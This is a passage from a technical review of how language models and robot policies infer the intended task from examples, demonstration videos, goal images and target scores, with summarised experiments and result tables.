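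Other changes lowered performance more. With the standard way of computing answers, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points more than shuffling the correct set of labels did. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When Min and colleagues removed the labels or the inputs, the models did about as well as they did with no examples, or worse.

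They conclude that examples mainly help a model recognise a task it can already do, by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' theory, in which the input words are also evidence about the task. A prompt with film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" fits only one familiar task, so pairing each review with its correct label adds little information. Correct pairing adds much more when two tasks share the same inputs and labels, as in AmbiBench, where the sentences fit both tasks and the labels are just X and Y.

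Some losses were much larger than the average. GPT-J, one of the models, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts. Consistently reversed labels, unlike random ones, define a new rule that a model could learn. According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models ignored reversed labels and relied on the words' usual meanings, while large models could follow the reversal. Large models could also learn labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar".

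Later results don't fit a simple rule about how model size affects learning from reversed labels. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones. The small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) matched reversed sentiment labels about 52% of the time, so they didn't consistently follow either the examples or the labels' usual meanings. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters could learn reversed labels in tasks that depend on understanding the given text. The models and tasks differ too much between these studies to identify why the results differ.

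Wrong examples matter more when the model must infer an unfamiliar rule, such as the meaning of an unknown operator. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the damage from one corrupted example in such prompts depended on its position. It also matters whether the errors are consistent. Tong and colleagues gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model addition examples in which a multiplication sign replaced every plus sign but the answers were still sums. The model's confidence in the correct sum recovered as the number of examples grew, but it stayed low when the wrong sign varied from one example to the next.

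### How Gemma-2 combines clear and ambiguous examples

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) used verb pairs such as put/put, which fit both copying and the past tense, to trace how Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, identifies the task internally. In a Transformer, each position in the text can receive information from earlier positions. The researchers cut a connection between two positions by replacing what one receives from the other with values computed from a prompt of random words.

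They first kept only the simplest route, in which each output verb reads from its own input verb, and the position where the answer begins reads from all the output verbs and the new input. Each example then contributes independently of the others. The table compares this route with the full model.

| Examples in the prompt | Clear examples among them | Full model | Without connections between examples |
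|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99% | 93% |
| 10 | 7 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 5 | 98% | 80% |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 56% |
| 3 | 3 | 96% | 84% |
| 3 | 2 | 98% | 66% |
| 3 | 1 | 66% | 34% |

Most of the reduced model's wrong answers were copies of the input verb. Pairs like put/put should favour neither task, but here they evidently acted as evidence for copying. Restoring connections between examples corrected this. With three clear examples out of ten, restoring those between neighbouring inputs and neighbouring outputs raised the score from 56% to 68%. Restoring a larger set of connections, which also included the separator between each input and its output, raised it to about 90%.

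Two explanations seemed possible. Information might pass from clear examples to ambiguous ones, so that put/put comes to represent the past tense, or from ambiguous examples to clear ones, so that the clear ones can override them. To test these explanations, Bakalova and colleagues changed the information that the answer position receives from each kind of example, using values from prompts that contained only one kind.

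Changing the ambiguous examples made little difference. Accuracy was 90% before and 90% or 94% after, depending on which prompt supplied the values. This counts against the first explanation. When the values for the clear examples came from a prompt with only clear examples, accuracy fell from 90% to 46%, although those values still represented the past tense. This fits the second explanation. A clear example guides the model much better if the model has processed it together with the ambiguous ones.

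At each position, the model can use information only from that position and earlier ones, so it processes a clear example at the start without information from the ambiguous examples that follow. This may be a reason to put clear examples last. The experiment didn't test this because it placed them at random. It also covered only one task in one small model.

The same method helps explain the results with random labels. In four of five tasks, including naming a country's capital, the model failed when the answer position read from mismatched pairs such as France/London. In the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy, apparently because a list of athletes and sports is enough to identify the task even if the pairs are wrong.

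### Ambiguous and identifying examples compared

The Gemma study used pairs that fit both tasks exactly. Tong and colleagues tested a looser kind of ambiguity on two larger Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters. One task was to name the sport associated with a country, and the other was to name the person associated with a company. For each task, they made a pool of ten "identifying" pairs, which point strongly to one rule (for example, a country and its distinctive national sport), and a pool of ten "ambiguous" pairs, which several rules could explain. They used the same test questions for both pools.

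| Task | Examples | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 2 | 12.2% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| Sport | 4 | 15.1% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| Sport | 8 | 16.4% | 55.9% | 20.2% | 60.2% |
| Person | 2 | 73.5% | 90.8% | 71.3% | 94.0% |
| Person | 4 | 77.5% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 93.1% |
| Person | 8 | 82.0% | 99.0% | 64.8% | 84.5% |

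Both models did better with identifying examples than with ambiguous ones in every comparison. In the sport task, two identifying examples helped each model more than eight ambiguous ones did. The gap widened with more examples only in that task, from 5 to 40 points for the smaller model and from 16 to 40 for the larger, although Tong and colleagues report that it generally widens. In the person task, the gap stayed at about 17 points for the smaller model and shrank slightly for the larger one. The larger model also did worse in that task with eight examples of either kind than with two, so extra examples don't always help, even when they are informative.

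The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. Tong and colleagues repeated the test five times but always drew from the same ten pairs, so the repetitions don't show how the result would change with different pairs. The two pools may also differ in more than ambiguity. If the "ambiguous" sports follow another plausible rule, such as the most popular sport, they could mislead the model instead of leaving the task open. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes the same experiment in nearly identical words, so it doesn't count as a replication.

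### Which examples are worth adding?

An example is worth adding if the intended rule and a plausible rival give different outputs for it. Suppose a user wants to sort reviews by their final punctuation mark, and all the reviews with an exclamation mark so far are positive. Another positive review with an exclamation mark would not distinguish this rule from sorting by sentiment, but a positive review that ends in a full stop or an angry one that ends in an exclamation mark would.

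The most important rival rule to exclude is the one the model would otherwise follow. A user can identify it by giving the model an unlabelled review on which the rules disagree. If the answer follows sentiment, the prompt needs more examples whose labels contradict the sentiment rule, probably at least two. Gemma was right only 66% of the time when one of three examples was unambiguous, compared with 98% when two were. The ambiguous examples can stay if there is room, since they still show the format and the possible answers.

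If the model keeps following the rival feature, it makes sense to name the intended feature in the instruction or the labels, or to explain each example. Si and colleagues' results suggest that this can help more than adding examples, especially when the intended feature concerns the text's topic.

This procedure excludes only the rival rules the user has thought of. Asking the model to describe the rule, as Honovich and colleagues did, may reveal others, but the model may not apply the rule it describes.

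## Which parts of a demonstration should a robot copy?

Suppose someone films themselves picking up a mug by its handle, carrying it round a vase and setting it on a tray, then putting a spoon beside it. The video shows an object, a grip, a path, an order of steps and an end state, but not which of these matter. Someone prompting a language model can rule out an unintended rule by adding a line of text for which it and the intended rule give different answers. Doing the same for a robot would take another recording for every doubtful feature, such as one with a different path and another with a different grip. A policy that works from a single video therefore needs a prior expectation about what to copy.

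A robot can't copy everything in a demonstration, because the demonstration video and the robot's execution can differ in length, viewpoint, body, layout and even the particular object (*HOST*, 2026). Copying only the result can also be a mistake. In an example from *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019), a person moves a box of crackers and puts a bowl on the stove. The box ends up in a new place, but moving it wasn't part of the goal.

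### What SimpleICL follows and what it ignores

In *In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called SimpleICL to follow a fixed set of four features of a human video and to ignore three kinds of variation.

| Feature of the video | Rule | With the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Follow | Pick it up and place it, don't push it |
| Object | Follow | Take the mug, wherever it now stands |
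| Order | Follow | Mug first, then spoon |
| Manner of handling | Follow | Hold the handle, not the body |
| Position | Ignore | Where the mug stood, and so the exact path of the hand |
| The person's habits | Ignore | Speed, way of reaching, exact angle of the grip, look of the hand |
| Scene | Ignore | Lighting, background colour, unrelated objects |

The distinctions between these features are finer than the table shows. The part of the mug that the hand holds counts, but the angle of its grip doesn't. Small shifts in position don't count, but Li and colleagues treat extreme ones as a different task. The table has no row for the end state. The action and the objects imply that the mug should end up on the tray, but no row covers which way its handle should point.

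They consider the four features sufficient for most common manipulation tasks, and think that following more would make the policy too rigid.

### How training pairs teach the difference

Each training example pairs a human video with a recording of a robot doing the same task. The policy learns to predict the robot's actions, so it learns to use whatever in the video helps to predict them. If the mug is always in the same place in both recordings, the policy can predict the gripper's path by copying the hand's, without learning to find the mug. It has to learn to find the mug if the mug is somewhere else in the robot's recording, because the hand's path no longer predicts the gripper's path well.

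When the policy was meant to follow a feature, the designers kept that feature the same within each pair and varied it between pairs recorded in the same scene. In one pair, the person and the robot both press a soap dispenser. In another, with the same dispenser and tray, they both put the dispenser on the tray. Other pairs show a banana and an apple picked up in either order, or a mug held by the handle in one pair and by the body in the next. The robot's camera image doesn't show which of these tasks to do, so the policy has to use the video.

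The training videos showed several people, with bare hands and with gloves of different colours, under varied lighting and from different camera angles, while the robot's recording stayed the same. This variation was meant to teach the policy to ignore people's habits and the scene.

Much of this variety takes little extra work. After recording a set of tasks in one scene, the team moves a few objects or changes the lighting and records the tasks again. They can then pair a human video from one version of the scene with a robot recording from another. For example, five human videos and five robot recordings of a task, one of each per version of the scene, give up to 25 pairs. According to Li and colleagues, one robot can produce up to 3,000 valid pairs in a working day.

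To test whether this matters, they trained a second policy on pairs in which the video and the robot recording had nearly identical layouts. The table gives success rates on the real robot.

| What differed at test time | Pairs across layouts | Pairs with matching layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Position of the object | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Look of the hand | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Person and style of movement | 0.80 | 0.79 |
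| Lighting | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Background colour | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Clutter | 0.75 | 0.66 |

When the object had moved, the second policy tended to go to the place shown in the video. With the mug, its gripper would close on empty table. The two policies did equally well when nothing had changed, so a test that repeats the layout of the video would not have revealed the problem.

### Grips are harder to learn than order

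In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed the variation between pairs, so that each object in the training data had only one action or one grip, and each scene only one order. For example, red chopsticks were always rotated, and green ones were always put onto another bowl. They then measured how often the robot did what the video showed. The figures below are averages over three objects or sets of objects.

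| Feature | With varied training examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 89% | 82% |
| Order | 96% | 94% |
| Grip | 82% | 49% |

Each object in the grip test could be held in two ways, such as a cup by its handle or its body, so 49% is about what a robot would get if it ignored the video when choosing its grip. The policy probably learned another shortcut. If every cup in training is held the same way, the policy can predict the grip from the cup's appearance and doesn't need to check the hand in the video.

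Li and colleagues conclude that a policy can learn the order in which to move objects without special data, but needs to see the same object held in different ways to learn about grips. The drop for grips is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison with order may not be quite fair. The order test used snacks, cups and bags that were absent from training, so the policy had no learned order to override. A grip is also a small detail in the image, while a change of order alters which object moves first.

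### Success when the scene leaves the task open

The main test on the real robot had eight new tasks at three levels of difficulty. The tasks included weighing an object, pulling a drawer and serving tea. The other two policies, Fast-WAM and π0.5, take written instructions.

| Level | SimpleICL | Fast-WAM | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one possible task, one way to do it | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
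| Medium: several possible tasks | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Hard: several valid versions of the task itself, such as two plates to wipe | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

At the easy level, the task can be inferred from the scene, and SimpleICL has almost no advantage over Fast-WAM. At the medium level, Fast-WAM is still ahead on three of the eight tasks. SimpleICL leads on all eight only at the hard level.

These results don't separate the effect of the video from that of the training data. Simulated tests separate the two better, although their demonstrator was also a robot, which makes copying easier. In scenes that combined several existing tasks, SimpleICL succeeded in 72% of attempts after training on 18,000 purpose-built demonstrations and in 40% after training on 27,500 ordinary ones. A version trained on the purpose-built data but given no video still succeeded in 62%, presumably because it could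 use the written instruction. On seven new tasks, however, the success rate was 66% with the video and 26% without it. The purpose-built data thus seem to account for most of the gain on existing tasks, while new tasks depend more on the video.

SimpleICL's results depended on learning to predict future camera images as well as on the data. Without the prediction training, its success rate fell to 20% in the combined scenes and 18% on the new tasks.

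### Adding the intended movement to the prompt

Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, add more information to the prompt without changing the choice of features. Their prompts are recordings of the robot while a person steers it by remote control. In a cluttered scene, the first movements towards a mug may look much like movements towards a bowl behind it. So at every step of the recording, the method adds five points that show where the gripper will be in the camera image between that step and the end of the recording. In pick-and-place tasks, the points roughly mark the approach, the grasp, the carrying and the placing.

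The policy also learns to predict five such points for its own scene before it chooses an action, which is the "visual reasoning" of the title. During training, the designers randomly hid some of the points that were not in the prompt, so that the policy could still act when its predicted points were wrong or missing.

They compared this policy with ICRT, an earlier policy of the same basic design that uses no points, and with versions that used the points in only one of the two places. The real robot attempted six new poking tasks and six new pick-and-place tasks, ten times each. Picking up the right object but placing it incorrectly earned half credit.

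| Policy | Real robot, poking | Real robot, pick and place | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points (ICRT) | 48.3% | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Predicts points, none in the prompt | 51.7% | 40.8% | 27.2% |
| Points in the prompt, predicts none in use | 65.0% | 46.7% | 54.1% |
| Both | 71.7% | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Points in the prompt raised the average in all three columns. Predicting them helped on the real robot but lowered success in simulation from 54.1% to 33.3%. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues suspect that the simulated training data had too little variety for the policy to learn to predict points reliably, and that its prediction errors then caused errors in its actions.

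The other ablations are small. On one task, with ten attempts per version, predicting the points every eight steps worked about as well as predicting them at every step and was roughly eight times faster. On another task, the full policy scored between 55% and 65% with one demonstration, 70% with two and 65% with three, so extra demonstrations made no clear difference.

The predicted points also help to distinguish failures caused by attempting the wrong task from those caused by clumsy movement. Among 20 failed attempts at putting a tomato in a grey bowl, the points led to the wrong object or the wrong bowl in 40%. For poking a toy hippo, the figure was 45%. In the remaining failures, the robot had the right target but failed to grip, place or poke it.

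Five points on an image are fairly good at identifying the mug to take and the tray to put it on. But they are too coarse to distinguish reliably between the mug's handle and its body, so it remains unclear which the robot should grip. They also show a detour round a vase without showing whether the detour matters, so it remains unclear whether the robot should copy that path.

### Training a robot to copy the path

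Unlike SimpleICL, *Entangle* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the robot follow the route and timing of the video. It therefore pairs each robot recording with a human video that has the same viewpoint, layout and moments of contact. For about 5,300 pairs, people re-enacted the robot's movements while watching the recording. For another 16,000, AI tools replaced the robot's arms in the recording with human ones.

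Matching pairs alone may not be enough, because a policy can still recognise the task from the scene and carry it out in its usual way. The designers therefore added a second training loss, which compares the predicted actions  with several recordings of the same task:

−log [ exp(−d(Â, A*)/τ) / Σ exp(−d(Â, A_j)/τ) ]

A* is the recording that belongs to the video, and the sum runs over all the recordings A_j of that task in the training batch, including A*. The distance d is the mean squared difference between two sequences of actions, and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to it. If the batch has two recordings of the task, and the robot carries the mug to the left of the vase in one and to the right in the other, a prediction halfway between the two recordings is equally far from both, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss approaches zero only if the prediction is much closer to the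 path in the video than to the other path.

One test required the robot to get past an obstacle by going through the same opening the person had used. The policy scored 62 out of 100 with the extra loss and 20 without it. Without the loss, the robot drifted towards an average path and hit the obstacle. Over all six test tasks, the loss raised the average score from 64.7 to 83.5.

Copying the movement more closely did not always produce a better result. The policy scored 76 on wringing a towel with the extra loss and 83 without it. In another trial, the person in the video swung a cloth in a circle and tossed it. The policy with the loss matched the circular movement better but failed to toss the cloth, while the policy without it moved differently but tossed the cloth successfully. Xiang and colleagues also showed the robot a person passing a pen from hand to hand and putting it in a holder,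 then gave the robot an empty table. It made the same motions with nothing in its grippers. They take this as evidence that the policy follows the video, though a user who wanted the pen put away would call it a failure.

Learning the path also took more data. The policy could learn the intended order, destination or tool from 10% to 25% of the pairs, but it needed 50% to 100% to learn to wring the towel and keep to the route.

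The policy trained with strict pairing could still sometimes adapt to new scenes. After seeing a video of a person sweeping a block with a brush, the robot swept with a banana when there was no brush. This seems to conflict with the SimpleICL experiment, in which the policy trained on matching layouts often failed when the object had moved. But Xiang and colleagues report only individual cases of such transfer, without success rates.

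### Does a fixed list settle the question?

If the robot's table has no vase, a policy trained as in SimpleICL should carry the mug to the tray by any convenient path, while one trained as in Entangle should make the detour. The same video leads to different behaviour because the designers chose different training pairs. The video leaves open what the person in it meant, so SimpleICL's list is a convention chosen by the designer, not something inferred from the video.

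This can still be a good solution, because a user who knows the convention knows to take care with the grip and not to worry about the lighting. Most of the choices on the list are also sensible. For example, almost all users want the gripper to close where the mug is now, rather than where it was in the demonstration.

However, some everyday tasks are exceptions. A full mug, for example, has to move slowly and stay upright. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some uses call for copying the speed, but say they left it out for now to keep the boundaries clear. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, a policy whose training never linked the video's speed to the robot's has a prior close to zero for "copy the speed", and no video can change that. Two identical mugs cause a different problem because they differ only in position. The designers avoided this by allowing only one copy of the target object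 in each scene.

People can also easily mistake a departure from the video for an improvement. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a prompt in which a person drops an egg too early and makes a mess, while the company's robot does the step properly. The company says its model treats the demonstration as "a specification of the goal, not a trajectory to reproduce". Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* similarly presents it as a strength that its fine-tuned models reach the same goal with other grips, movements and tools. But with a mug of hot tea, switching from the handle to the body would be an error. As Huang and colleagues note, a robot can move an object to the correct destination without using a required handle grasp, so a score based only on the end state would miss the error.

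What a robot can copy also depends on its own scene. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a benchmark of four levels. If the mug is where it was in the video, the robot should reproduce the movement. If the mug has moved, the robot should reach the same end state by another path. If the mug is a different one, the robot should do the same kind of task. If there is only a glass without a handle, a rule to copy the grip on the handle cannot apply, but the robot should still serve the same purpose.

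Their benchmark doesn't tell the policy which level applies. After training on ten demonstrations of each task, four policies succeeded on real robots in 42%, 42%, 39% and 29% of attempts at the four levels. The policy that did best on the first three fell from 56% to 29% when the robot had to use a different kind of object. Later policies score higher overall on the benchmark. *RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.7% on tasks from the training set, and *JEPA-ICL* (2026) reports 85.5% on other tasks after ten demonstrations of each. These averages don't show how well the policies handle substitute objects.

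### Letting the user choose what to copy

A user can settle some of these points with an instruction. In *JEDI* (2026), the robot receives both demonstrations and an instruction. When the instruction didn't specify the order of the objects, the robot followed the demonstrated order in 84.1% of attempts. When the instruction gave the opposite order, the robot completed the instructed order in 78.8% of attempts. Order seems to be one of the easier features to learn, so an instruction might not override a demonstrated grip or path as readily.

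A prompt can specify speed separately. *π0.7* (2026) trains a robot model with labels for the speed and quality of each recording, so that a user can later ask for fast or careful work. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) similarly lets the user set levels for qualities such as speed or smoothness. The user can ask for something different each time, but only using labels the designer chose. Labels are less useful for a manner that is hard to describe. *Just Like This* (2026) gives the example of opening a door, where a demonstration can show the intended mechanism and timing.

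Other methods let the user point out the relevant features. In *CIVIL* (2025), people mark them while they demonstrate. *CIVIL* warns that training a robot to ignore colour or background can confuse it when a user does care about them. SimpleICL's third rule carries the same risk. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses an instruction such as "Stay away" and the recorded movement to select the parts of the robot's state that matter.

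For the mug, the simplest combination would be a video and a short remark such as "copy how I hold it, the route doesn't matter". The evidence suggests this would work only if the training data contain the same object with different grips and routes, along with remarks specifying which to copy.

Several demonstrations can reveal some of what matters to a person, even if the person doesn't explain it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) relies on people's tendency to keep a feature steady when they care about it. If the mug's path varies widely between recordings, the path may be unimportant, or the recordings may have failed to show how it should go, so the robot asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. With only one video, there are no other recordings to compare, so a robot using this method can't tell whether the person cared about the handle.

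## What does a goal image or a target score leave unsaid?

A goal image shows no movements, so the policy doesn't have to work out which ones to copy. For the mug, it could be a photograph of the mug on the tray with the spoon beside it. A target score, such as the number of points the robot should earn, shows neither the movements nor the result, so the policy has to know from training what earns points. Designers train policies for both kinds of prompt in much the same way, by labelling each recording with the result or score the robot actually achieved.

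### How a recording becomes an example of reaching a goal

Suppose a robot tries to put a mug on a shelf but leaves it on a tray. The recording doesn't show how to reach the shelf, but it does show how to get the mug onto the tray, and a method called goal relabelling uses it for that. The designers take an episode with images o_1, …, o_T and actions a_1, …, a_T, pick a later image, usually the last, and label it as the goal g. They then train the policy to maximise

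Σ log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, g), summed over t = 1 to T, with g = o_T.

The policy learns which action came next in episodes that ended like the picture. To direct the policy, users replace g with a picture of the result they want.

*RT-Sketch* applied this to about 80,000 recordings that people had made for a robot that follows written instructions, so nobody had to take separate goal photographs. Gato got similar practice from prompts taken from the ends of episodes. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses no human demonstrations. Its agent records its own attempts, labels each with the goal it reached, learns to imitate them and then repeats the process with the improved policy.

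Relabelled recordings aren't always good examples. In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) describe any episode as a suboptimal demonstration of reaching its final state. If the robot circled the table before putting the mug down, the policy learns to circle too. When they added imitation to another learning method, it helped only if they restricted it to actions that brought the agent closer to the goal, according to a learned estimate.

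### What a goal image leaves out

The photograph of the mug looks the same whether the robot held the handle or the body. It also doesn't show whether the robot may lift the vase out of the way and put it back. For some tasks, an image of the end state can't specify the task at all. One task in *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) is to put an object in a container and then return it to its original position. The last image would match the first, so a robot that did nothing would also match the goal image.

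In *RT-Trajectory*, Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023) compared goal images with drawings of the gripper's path. Each drawing is a curve on a blank image, with colour showing the timing and circles marking where the gripper closes and opens. A second version also uses colour to show the gripper's height. The researchers trained each policy on the same set of about 73,000 demonstrations and tested it on seven new skills, such as folding a towel and turning a swivel chair.

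| Prompt | Success on new skills |
|---|---|
| Written instruction | 16.7% |
| Goal image | 26% |
| Drawn path | 50% |
| Drawn path with height | 67% |

The gap in results between the goal image and the drawn path reflects more than the missing route, because the policy given goal images was also sensitive to backgrounds, which the drawings omit. The rise from 50% to 67% is easier to interpret, because the two kinds of drawing differ only in whether they show height. Height helped most when the flat drawing was ambiguous, for example about how far down to reach for an object on a chair.

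Another way to fill the gaps is to supply a series of goals. *π0.7* uses images of the near future from several cameras, including ones on the robot's wrists. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, but a wrist image can show it. A separate image generator produces the images during the task, so the user doesn't have to specify the grip but doesn't choose it either.

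### What a goal image includes by accident

Besides leaving things out, a goal image fixes irrelevant details such as the lighting and the background, which *CrayonRobo* (2025) counts as excess information.

*RT-Sketch* measures the effect of clutter on two policies of the same design, one prompted with goal images and the other with line sketches. The robot had to move one object near another in 15 scenes, each with five to nine unrelated objects added. The error is the distance in the camera image between where the objects ended up and where they should have been.

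| Scene | Prompt | Average error | Attempts with excessive retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without added objects | Goal image | 3.89 pixels | 33% |
| Without added objects | Sketch | 3.49 pixels | 6% |
| With added objects | Goal image | 7.95 pixels | 67% |
| With added objects | Sketch | 4.78 pixels | 13% |

With goal images, the robot often picked up the wrong object, put it down and started again. The researchers reused existing goal images and added the objects to the table afterwards, so the images apparently didn't show them. A policy that tried to match the whole image would have had a reason to move the added objects.

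Sketches have a drawback too. Those in the table were outlines traced over a photograph. With freehand drawings, the error for the same skill was 7.21 pixels, even without added objects.

A policy can also ignore a detail that the picture does show. When the goal was a can or bottle standing upright, both policies tended to put it in the right place and stop without turning it. A policy given written instructions turned it upright. Position error alone would not reveal this failure, because it was lower with goal images (4.18 pixels) than with instructions (7.84 pixels).

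### Combining words and pictures

VIMA's prompts mix words and pictures, because words can supply some of what a picture leaves out and pictures can show objects that are hard to describe. A prompt can replace "this" and "that" in "put this into that" with pictures, define a made-up word such as "dax" with a picture, or show video frames of a movement to follow. It can also state what the robot must avoid, which an image of the end state can't show.

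Software first finds the objects in each image and gives the policy only their positions and cropped pictures, which removes most of the background. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this is why the policy needed relatively little training data.

They tested it in simulation on four increasingly difficult levels: new positions, new combinations of familiar objects and textures, new objects, and new tasks. At the hardest level, it succeeded up to 2.9 times as often as alternatives, including a version of Gato's design, trained on the same data. With a tenth of the data, it still succeeded 2.7 times as often as the best alternative. But the largest models had only 200 million parameters, and the robot used ready-made skills such as "pick and place", so the tests are little guide to gripping or to how well current robots generalise.

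### Goal images made from instructions

Goal images are often difficult to obtain, as *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) points out, because someone may have to arrange the result before photographing it. Many recent systems instead take a written instruction and use an image editor to alter the robot's current camera view so that it shows the result. The lighting and clutter in the edited image largely match the scene, which avoids much of the problem in the *RT-Sketch* experiment.

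*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in CALVIN, a simulated environment. The same policy received either an instruction alone or an instruction with a generated image, and had to complete up to five steps in a row.

| Steps in a row | Instruction only | Instruction and image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 37.8% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 47.3% |
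| 4 | 2.0% | 36.8% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 30.9% |

The comparison may be unfair to instructions, because the policy was built to use goal images. But the image contains no new information from the user, since the editor works from the same instruction and a view of the same scene, so the gain must come from presenting the task in a form the policy can use more easily. The image can't resolve an ambiguity in the user's wording. If the user doesn't specify where on the tray the mug should go, the editor picks a spot, and the policy receives a precise target that the user never chose.

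Across nine image generators, the policies' success correlated strongly with whether the image changed the right object (0.92 and 0.95 for the two policies tested) and put it in the right place (0.90 and 0.88), but only weakly with photorealism (0.25 and 0.07). Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image produced more realistic pictures than the much smaller model that Chatterjee and colleagues had trained. Yet the policy from the table above completed five steps in only 4.4% of attempts with Gemini's pictures, compared with 30.9% with the smaller model's.

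The smaller model marks where the object is, then where it should end up, and then draws the picture. Without the second mark, success over five steps fell from 30.9% to 3.5%. For a single step, its images worked almost as well as real images of the correct result (73.1% and 73.6%), so most of the remaining single-step failures probably had other causes. Gemini did better on a second benchmark (12.5% against 8.3%), but the difference was only four attempts out of 96.

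Generated images can also help VLAs originally trained without them. *GIFT* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds an image of the final result to existing models with one pass of further training. One model's success rate rose from 74.5% to 80.5% in scenes matched to real ones, and from 61.3% to 74.7% when the lighting, backgrounds and other details varied. About two thirds of the larger gain came from opening and closing drawers, where success rose from 28.3% to 64.7%. Success at picking up a can fell slightly, from 89.6% to 87.6%. A picture of the result may help more with where things should end up than with how to grip them, but two tasks are too few to establish that.

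### Asking for a score

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) replaced the goal image with a number. Their method applies to tasks that give rewards, such as points in a game. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. At each step of a recording, the designers insert the return-to-go, R̂, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. The model then trains on sequences of the form

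R̂_1, s_1, a_1, R̂_2, s_2, a_2, …

where s is what the agent observes and a is its action. It learns to predict each action from everything before it. In use, the user sets the first return, and software subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next target is 7.

A target score allows a model to do better than most of its training data. In one example, the training data were random walks through a network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step before the destination. Some of the walks happened to follow short routes. When the model targeted the highest return it estimated was possible at each point, it produced the shortest paths.

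A target score specifies only what the designers chose to reward. If the robot earns one point for getting the mug onto the tray, a target of 1 doesn't rule out spilling the tea. A score also doesn't show whether the robot made a good decision or got lucky.

### When the high scores were lucky

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which always gives a return of 5, and a gamble, which gives 10 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's return is 1 on average. The training data contain 1,000 episodes, half with each action. About 50 of them end with a return of 10, and the agent gambled in all of those.

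Half of the episodes are gambles, and a tenth of those pay 10. Since 5% of all episodes pay 10, Bayes' rule gives the model's probability of gambling, given a return of 10, as 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. A user who asks for 10 therefore gets a model that always gambles and earns 1 on average, while a user who asks for 5 gets 5. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model has already learned correctly what agents did in episodes that paid 10, but the user wanted to know how to earn as much as possible.

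*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which no target score makes the model reliably choose the better action. Every episode scores either 1 or 0. One action scores 1 with a probability of 0.9 but appears in only 10% of the data, and the other scores 1 with a probability of 0.1 and appears in 90%. Both actions therefore account for equally many of the successes, so a model given a target of 1 picks each half the time. It averages 0.5, although always choosing the better action would average 0.9. A target of 0 makes it choose the worse action almost every time.

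They also proved when the method does work. The target must occur in the data from every starting point, actions must nearly always have the same result, and the target must fall by each reward received. With unlimited data and a model that fits them perfectly,

target − average return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

H is the number of steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. α is the lowest probability, over all starting points, that a recording reaches the target, and ε is the highest probability that an action has anything other than its usual result. If ε is 0, the model reaches its target on average. With its payoffs divided by 10, the gamble has α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and H = 1, so the limit on the shortfall is 2.2. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing here, because the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway.

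Problems can arise even when luck plays no part, because high returns may be very rare in the data. In another of their examples, every action has a fixed result, but the number of recordings needed grows about tenfold for every two steps added to the episode. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance follows the target return up to about the highest return in the data and drops sharply beyond it.

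Return conditioning also has trouble with recordings that are each only partly good. One might reach the halfway point quickly and then fail, while another gets there slowly but finishes well. Combining the two good halves is called stitching. Older methods that estimate the value of each step can do it, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return conditioning in general can't. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central limitation of the approach.

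### Rewarding the decision instead of the luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proposed changing the label so that it depends only on what the agent controls. Their method sorts the recordings into groups that should help to predict what the agent does but not how the environment responds. It then replaces each recording's return with the average return of its group and trains the policy on these averages.

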